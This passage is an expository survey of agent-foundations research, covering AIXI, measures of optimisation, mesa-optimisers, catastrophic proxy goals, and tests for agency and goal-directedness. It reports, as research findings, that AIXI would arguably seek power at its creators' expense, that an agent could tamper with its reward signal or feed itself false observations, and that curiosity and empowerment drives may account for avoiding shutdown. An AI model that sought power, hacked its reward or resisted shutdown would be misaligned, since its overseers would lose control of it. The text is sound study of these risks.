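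Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, approaches the best achievable average performance in every computable environment, whatever its reference machine. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet its standard of success by falling into a trap where nothing good is achievable, because performing badly is then the best any agent can do. This is a problem for people who turned to theory because some mistakes would be permanent.

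### An agent that no computer can run

No program can calculate K for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, you need to know whether any shorter program still running will eventually print it and stop, and Turing's argument rules out a general method for this. So neither AIXI nor the intelligence score is computable.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and no one can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could have designed a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter also deny that efficiency is part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems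 right about how we use the word, but it means that the ideal agent may be a poor guide to the best agent that a given computer could run.

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, is at least as good, in a sense he defines precisely, as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and uses at most t steps per turn. It needs about t × 2^l steps per turn, which is about 10³⁰ times t even when l is only 100. AIXItl can also fail completely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, describes a prior that stops it from taking any action.

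AIXI also isn't part of the environment it models. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a successor that is part of its environment. Researchers have also used idealised devices called reflective oracles to let powerful agents reason about one another.

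### Where the reward comes from

In Legg and Hutter's model, the reward comes from the environment. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and determines the reward. In a real machine, the reward would be a signal in some physical component, and an agent that could reach the component could set the signal itself. Legg and Hutter compare this to a person taking drugs. The problem may also have a more dangerous version. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

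Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function on the agent's whole history. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can claim a prize once, worth 1 − 1/t if claimed at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

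The change also requires Wyeth and Hutter to decide how to treat programs that stop producing observations. AIXI considers some of these programs, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Many researchers treat the resulting missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one could equally treat it as ignorance about what happens next. They then calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which in this setting uses the utility of the worst possible continuation.

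The two readings can recommend opposite actions. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the environment stops before giving it. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2^(−t), so always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If stopping means death, always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because 1 is the smallest possible reward. Always choosing action 2 then has an expected value of 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

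Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. Interpreting it as ignorance also makes the values easier to approximate in some cases. But they call their analysis exploratory, and they don't think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. Somebody also has to choose the utility function, and using one doesn't remove the original difficulty. The function still depends on what the agent observes, so an agent that could feed itself false observations might raise its utility without improving anything else.

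### What people have used the definition for

Legg and Hutter hoped that others would turn the definition into a test. A tester could generate random programs, use them as environments, and weight an agent's result in each one by the program's length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) took up the project but warned that it wasn't straightforward.

The definition has been more useful for thinking about the limits of intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, use the score to describe intelligence as a continuum that runs past human level, with AIXI at the far end, but say that their use of it is "not literal". They define artificial superintelligence by comparing a system with large groups of human experts, without calculating a score. They also point out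 that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared either with a language model's design and training method or, once it has been given the same training data, with the finished model.

The theory may also help explain why current methods work. Developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, and a model that predicts data well can also compress that data, so one can see this training as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method. Genewein and colleagues think this somewhat supports the idea that current methods could go much further, although they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also say that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell anyone how to build an engine. However, engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate how efficient a particular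 engine could be, while nobody can yet use AIXI to calculate how capable a particular AI system could become.

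## Defining optimisation

Legg and Hutter's score compares agents across every computable environment. A definition of optimisation can be narrower. It need only let us judge whether one system in one world is pushing that world towards a few favoured states, and how strongly. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair roughly describes optimisation as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. Altair's group, Dovetail, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that people tend to recognise optimisation when they see it but have no accepted formal definition. The group considers the lack of a definition a core problem because it thinks powerful AI would be dangerous through its ability to optimise its surroundings.

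Researchers have tried to define optimisation by how unlikely a result was, by whether a system gets back on course after a disturbance, and by whether the system carries out a search internally. These approaches classify some ordinary cases differently, including a ball rolling into a valley, a growing tree, a chess program and a person building a house.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The optimisation power behind an outcome x is

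OP(x) = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as x).

Each extra bit of optimisation halves the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached. Reaching the best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes takes 10 bits. Reaching the second best of eight takes 2 bits, because two of the eight rank at least that high.

The number of bits depends on whose ranking we use. An outcome that I rank second of eight and you rank last is worth 2 bits by my ranking and 0 by yours. One could toss a coin 30 times, say that somebody wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and credit that person with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal has to make the data shorter to describe. Naming this sequence as the goal takes about 30 bits, no fewer than listing the tosses, so the goal explains nothing.

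The number of bits also depends on how we weight the possible outcomes. Divide the valley into 1,024 patches of equal size, and suppose the ball stops in the lowest one. If every patch counts equally, that is 10 bits. But Yudkowsky wants us to use the probabilities that would hold without optimisation. Gravity would presumably still act, so the ball was almost certain to reach the bottom and scores about 0. Similarly, a tree scores very highly compared with random arrangements of its atoms, but close to 0 compared with what a planted seed normally grows into. If random moves would beat a certain chess opponent once in a million games, a program that wins gets 19.9 bits. A house scores highly on any sensible count, because wind and rain are very unlikely to turn a pile of bricks into a house.

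To measure optimisation, someone has to decide what the world would have been like without the optimiser. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a critic argues that choosing this default is essentially the whole problem. It's easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, but the measure can reflect this only if the default probabilities already do. The same critic imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts for far more bits, though it takes no more effort. Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate matter. Writing Deep Blue took its programmers a one-time effort, while the program has to find good moves in every game.

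A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) looks for a measure based on utilities instead, and lists six natural requirements. Small changes in the inputs should change the measure only slightly. Changing the zero point of the utility scale shouldn't affect the measure, and neither should changing the unit, since both are arbitrary. The measure should be zero when expected utility stays the same, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. Finally, the measure for an uncertain result should be the average of the measures for its possible outcomes. Any measure that meets all six requirements is expected utility, rescaled so that the default scores zero.

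Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement and measuring optimisation as the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would do at least as well. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, making the good one certain counts as 1 bit and raising its probability to 75% counts as about 0.19 bits. Extra disturbance that doesn't improve the result adds nothing to the measure. A commenter doubted that the measure should follow expected utility at all, asking why robbing someone and getting away with it should count as less optimisation than working a menial job if it brings in less money.

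### Recovering from disturbances

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation by how a system moves, without needing a default. An optimising system tends to evolve from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system has to include both the thing that does the optimising and the thing it acts on.

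Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess of x = 1, and at each step moves x a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The first step gives 1.004, and the guesses rise to 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916 and the program still ends up at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Not every initial guess works, though Flint says it can be any number. Starting from −1 leads to −1.41421, and starting from 100 makes the guesses grow without limit. The definition allows for this because a basin of attraction doesn't have to include every starting point.

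The ball is an optimising system too, because it still rolls to the bottom after a sideways push. Flint calls this a weak degree of optimisation, because a small barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. A tree can grow back even after someone cuts it off at the base. Flint's house example has builders, food and materials in a sealed chamber. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again in the morning. A chess program, together with its board and an opponent it nearly always beats, also qualifies, because it still wins after unexpected moves. Against an equally good opponent, the same program has no such tendency to win.

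Billiard balls don't qualify as an optimising system, because moving one while they're rolling changes where they come to rest. The bottle cap from Altair's list doesn't qualify either, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Any molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

Flint acknowledges that the definition is very close to what mathematicians call an attractor. It would cover many systems that don't call for the precautions people want for AI, such as an epidemic spreading through a city or a planet warming through its own feedbacks. Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimisers and looks for the more interesting cases among agents, which take further tests to identify.

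Flint offers two tests for telling the cases apart. The first is whether the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase does, but a tree doesn't. The second is whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it move the vase to another room. You'd have to edit the DNA in all of a tree's cells to give it differently shaped leaves. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place.

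*Optimization*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, treats the chess program Stockfish as more of an optimiser than a rolling ball because it's easier to predict that Stockfish will win than to predict its next move. We can predict the path of a ball on a rugged mountain by following it downhill step by step until it gets stuck in a pit, but we'd be wrong to expect it to steer around the pits to reach the bottom. This definition fits how people use the word "optimiser", but it makes optimisation depend partly on the observer, since a mind that could calculate all of Stockfish's moves wouldn't need to think about what Stockfish is aiming for.

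### Looking for a search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Under this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it is. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude plants, which in their view follow rules of thumb that evolution selected.

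| System | Bits of optimisation | Flint's definition | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | about 0 if the default includes gravity | yes, weakly | no |
| Growing tree | many against random atoms, few against a normal seed | yes | no |
| Chess program | many against random moves | yes, with an opponent it usually beats | yes, if it searches through moves |
| Person building a house | very many | yes | yes |

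The definition matters for AI because training searches through the possible settings of a neural network and might produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. In their example, an agent is trained to reach the doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so the agent may learn either. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, it may skilfully navigate to the red objects instead.

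If an optimiser has to search, then a program that chooses its chess moves by searching is one, but a program that plays identical chess by looking up moves in a huge table isn't. That seems odd if we only care about what a system does, but it makes sense if we want to predict what it would do in new situations, where the table has no entries. It's less clear what it means for an objective to be "explicitly represented" in a brain or a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues also say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

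Researchers have since found signs of planning in trained networks. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the separate search that normally runs on top of it. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, often represents a possible rhyme before it starts the line. When they suppressed that word, the model ended the line with a different one. These results show that networks can learn to look ahead without anyone programming them to, but not that they compare many plans against an explicit objective.

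### What strong optimisation does to an approximate goal

The nail factory in Wentworth's story is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure can fail in this way without disaster, and most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed reward have been harmless. Two papers from 2026 examine when the result would be catastrophic.

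Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world. They define an optimiser very generally, as a function that takes a value function g, a starting probability for each state of the world and a power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, all the probability moves to states where g is at or arbitrarily near its maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales.

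The agent's value function is catastrophic if every optimiser, starting with any probabilities that rule nothing out, drives expected human value towards its lowest possible level. It is η-catastrophic if expected human value always ends up at or below the level η.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser has these effects:

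| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

### When a flawed proxy can be catastrophic

Cross and colleagues prove results for three kinds of test. In the first, the world has a finite number of states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the agent and people disagree. Suppose people value every state below 1 and don't value all states equally. Then an agent that values the worst state at 1, and agrees with people about every other state, will prefer the worst state to all others. A world of 20 switches has about a million states, so a test would have to rule out even one error in a million to prevent this.

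If people consider m states perfect and use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. It must undervalue every perfect state, because otherwise some optimiser could end up in one, and it must overvalue a terrible one. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, a proxy must be wrong about at least 100 to be catastrophic. With fewer errors, some optimisers could still do badly, but not all of them would.

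The second kind of test applies to a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. An agent passes if, at a randomly sampled state, the probability that its values differ from ours by more than a tolerance α is less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy will pass. One example is the human value function with a very thin spike added at the worst state. Random sampling will almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

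This conclusion depends on the spike being arbitrarily thin. If there were a limit on how steeply the agent's values could change from one state to the next, the spike would have a minimum width, and a strict enough test that sampled everywhere would catch it. Cross and colleagues say their spiked function is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

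The third test is more reassuring. Human value depends on several attributes, such as how many meals a restaurant serves and how satisfied its customers are, and more of any attribute is always better. The agent cares about the same attributes but may trade them off differently. If the attributes can't grow without limit, a strong optimiser will end up on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. An η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. For example, an agent might serve as many meals as possible, however dissatisfied the customers are. But if people would value every efficient arrangement at 0.6 or more, no proxy of this kind can lead to an outcome they value below 0.6. This guarantee doesn't hold if the agent leaves out an attribute altogether.

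All these theorems concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one. To work that out, we'd need a probability for each proxy. Cross and colleagues consider giving simpler proxies higher probability, but then the answer depends on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's intelligence score does.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about human preferences. The designer fixes the agent's reward, which depends only on outcomes, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected reward.

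They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best that an agent could do with a policy chosen in complete ignorance. A robot with an untrained network will probably just fall over, which is useless but safe. The other is the result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much worse because the robot might rearrange the world to suit it. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold V that lies between the two. Let ε stand for the arbitrary-goal baseline plus a small allowance for how much it varies, and let p be the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

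(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what people want.

If V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. The 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the agent needs a long list of safe alternatives. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative and don't follow from the theorem.

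The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and that values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. The result depends mostly on the first assumption, which is hard to believe about people, since someone who hates one blackout will probably hate the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but they still assume that one group's value reveals nothing about another's. They argue that grouping wouldn't help much if each policy leads to one definite outcome and the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a large group, such as all the futures in which the power grid keeps working, then p for that group would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only about 4 bits.

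### Where a proxy stays harmless

Both papers find that weaker optimisation can make a bad proxy safer. Suppose an agent is wrong about one of a million states, and rates the worst as the best. A maximiser will always choose that state, which takes about 20 bits of optimisation. A quantiliser, which Cross and colleagues recommend exploring, picks at random from the options it ranks highest. If it picks from the top 1%, a target of about 6.6 bits, its chance of choosing the worst state is 1 in 10,000. That might still be too high if the agent chooses many times.

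Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called "Goldilocks' Law". Their agent is now rewarded by the proxy but penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than those policies. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't give the designer a way to find the right strength. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

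The information theorem also doesn't cover an agent whose designer keeps correcting the proxy as the agent works, or one rewarded for its actions rather than their results, such as a system trained to imitate people. Many current AI systems are also outside its scope because developers freeze them after training, and they no longer explicitly maximise any reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe, since a frozen system might still behave as if it were maximising a reward.

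## Deciding whether a system is an agent and what its goals are

Saying that a frozen AI system behaves as if it were maximising a reward describes it in terms of a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we have good reason to do this when it helps us predict what a system will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which we can't explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. Dennett calls prediction from physical laws and materials the physical stance. For the Go program AlphaGo, however, "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a lot, even when the program's neural network plays without searching ahead. A full description of that network would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. Predicting a system by treating it as a rational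 agent with beliefs and desires is the intentional stance.

A thermostat is a borderline case. We can say that it turns the heater on below 20°C, or that it wants the room to be at 20°C, and these are about equally simple. Levine distinguishes the two descriptions by connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the air conditioner stays on.

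A mathematical version of the intentional stance has to define what behaviour a goal predicts, even when the agent makes mistakes, and which other explanation the goal has to improve on. It also has to rule out goals invented to fit the data, as in Yudkowsky's coin-toss example.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues treat the two stances as rival hypotheses. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each action directly from what the system has observed and done. An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for it, but sometimes makes a mistake. The test needs a record of the system's observations and actions, a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals, each with a prior. Let D be the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the devices, and A the same probability averaged over all the agents. If both hypotheses start out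 equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

The researchers tried this in a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their own last move and whatever was in the next cell, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

| What the system did | More likely explanation | Approximate odds |
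|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| went straight to a balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route still counts as strong evidence of a goal because that balloon was hard to reach. Another system, which set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one, looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals. The random walk shows a weakness of the test, which has to divide all the probability between the two hypotheses even though neither explains the walk well.

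We can apply the same calculation to the thermostat. Suppose both hypotheses allow for a mistake 10% of the time. While the heater is attached, they predict the same actions, so watching the thermostat doesn't change the odds. After the rewiring, an agent that wanted 20°C and knew about the air conditioner would leave it off in a cold room. Each time the thermostat turns it on instead, the odds in favour of the device hypothesis are multiplied by nine, so after three times they are 729 to 1.

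The test can go wrong when something does the right thing by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If we look only at what the rock does, it is ideal for stopping the water, so the test may classify it as an agent.

If the devices include every program, weighted by Solomonoff's prior, the evidence for agency also stops growing at some point. One of those programs is a general planner with a particular goal added, so describing the system as an agent can save at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises slow programs.

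### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these numbers swap. A mouse that wants cheese and learns about the change will start going left.

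The test needs a list of variables (here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and experiments that change how each one depends on the others. It then works as follows:

1. Change how one variable works, keep the rest fixed, and record whether any other variable starts to follow a different rule. The mouse's choice does this when the ice or the location of the cheese changes.
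2. Cut the links that lead onwards from a variable. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would ignore changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a means.
3. Label a variable as a goal if the system still responds to it after this cut, and label the variable that responds as a decision. The response must also disappear when the decision no longer affects anything.

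The output is a diagram that shows each decision and goal and the agent it belongs to. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to changes. They work through examples on paper and report no experiments on real systems.

For example, one proposal to stop a recommender system from manipulating its users' opinions is to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for real clicks. But if developers fit that model to past users' behaviour, the system would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. That is because a change in how people reacted to recommended content would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations.

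The thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt to the air conditioner. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts. Language models may be an exception, since a model with frozen weights can change what it does after reading in its prompt that a tool now works differently.

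The procedure makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the diagram. If the researcher leaves out the real goal, the procedure will label a means to that goal as the goal itself.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

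MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. They need the system's policy, a utility function that it might be pursuing, and an environment in which they can try out other policies. For a single decision in situation s, they compare the system with policies of the form

π_β(a | s) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of action a in s).

At β = 0 such a policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. Each value of β gives the most random policy that achieves a certain expected utility, so the comparison assumes as little as possible about how the system works. The score uses whichever β best predicts the system's actions:

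score = [highest average of ln π_β(a | s) over all β] − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of possible actions. Subtracting ln(1/n) removes the accuracy that random guessing would achieve.

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best value of β is ln 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

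MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As the agent's rate of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, the score fell from 2.4 to 0.2. For optimal policies, enlarging the target from one square to four halved the score, from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the target is easier to reach. The researchers also used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. That score stayed between 32 and 35, since the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest squares of the target.

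Strangely, the thermostat scores as highly with the air conditioner as with the heater. In a simple model, each decision moves the room either towards 20°C or away from it. With the heater, the thermostat always moves the room towards 20°C and scores 0.69 per decision. It gets the same score with the air conditioner, even though it always moves the room away, because a negative β predicts this behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, since consistently doing the worst thing is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently doing the best, but they mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead. The score describes behaviour only in the conditions tested, so a test with the heater alone would not show what happens with the air conditioner.

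It also matters which outcomes the utility function can depend on. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can be predicted perfectly by assuming its goal is to take exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. Researchers have to choose some effect of the text instead, such as a change in a user's opinion, and may choose the wrong one.

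### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the mouse does as well as possible at that goal. This isn't much of a problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, because they prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. They treat the score as a measure of the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and the mouse's wandering gives no evidence that it is pursuing cheese.

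Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Experiments can separate some of these goals, but some more specific goal will always fit the results so far.

They also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and methods for working this out take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a practical problem for testing AI agents that work alongside one another. Orseau and colleagues already call their definition relative, because the answer depends on the observer's priors, so the broader conclusion is less of a break with the earlier work than it sounds.

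### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, sidestep the problem of finding the goal by giving the model one. They measure how fully it uses its abilities to pursue that goal:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it should get if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

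To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. They asked a model only to estimate the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated how well it would choose blocks if it made errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

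A low score could also mean that a model has other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. The method doesn't look for these other goals, which matter most for safety. The models tested are also much weaker than current ones. Levine cites a measure of the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. It had reached about 16 hours by May 2026. This measure tracks how much AI systems can do on their own, without defining what a goal is.

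### Agents as active predictors

All of these methods treat an agent as something that pursues high utility. In active inference, the goal is instead a probability distribution g over observations, and the agent uses the same kind of quantity to update its beliefs and to choose its actions.

Exact Bayesian updating is often too expensive, so the agent chooses from a limited family of simpler beliefs. After an observation x, it picks the belief q with the lowest variational free energy,

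F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact Bayesian belief) − ln p(x).

The KL divergence measures how far q is from the exact belief and is zero when they match. The other term is the agent's surprise at x, where p(x) is the probability it gave to x in advance. The surprise doesn't depend on q, so minimising F over q means choosing the available belief closest to the exact one.

To choose a policy, the agent minimises the expected free energy

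G(π) = Σ E[−ln g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

summed over future steps. The first part is how surprising the observations would be if g were a prediction. The second is the mutual information between the hidden state of the world, zₜ, and the observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn.

Since ln g acts as a utility function, minimising the first part is the same as maximising expected utility. A utility function can also be converted into a goal distribution by raising e to each utility and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if a controller in a chilly room assigns a utility of 1 to the room getting warmer, 0 to no change and −2 to getting colder, the goal distribution is about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

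Now suppose the controller assigns equal probability to being attached to a heater and to an air conditioner. Leaving the equipment off has no effect on the temperature and gives no evidence about which device is attached.

| Action | Expected utility | Expected surprise | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave it off | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| turn it on | −0.5 | 1.85 | 0.69 | 1.16 |

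A utility maximiser that looks only one step ahead leaves the equipment off, while the active predictor turns it on to find out what the equipment is attached to, and can then use what it has learned. A utility maximiser that planned further ahead might do the same, but with more calculation. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change what the utility maximiser does, but it makes the active predictor leave the equipment off, because the possible loss now outweighs the 0.69 units of information.

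An old objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine says the standard answers are that the agent compares its observations with its goals, not its predictions, and that it also values information. But this describes how an agent might work and doesn't give an observer a way to identify which systems are agents.

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes defining an agent as a representation of accumulated experience that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity leads the agent to situations it predicts badly, so that it can improve its model. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and the later state of its sensors. It is high when the agent has many options with reliable results. Kapelko argues that these two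 drives account for goals useful to almost any agent, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

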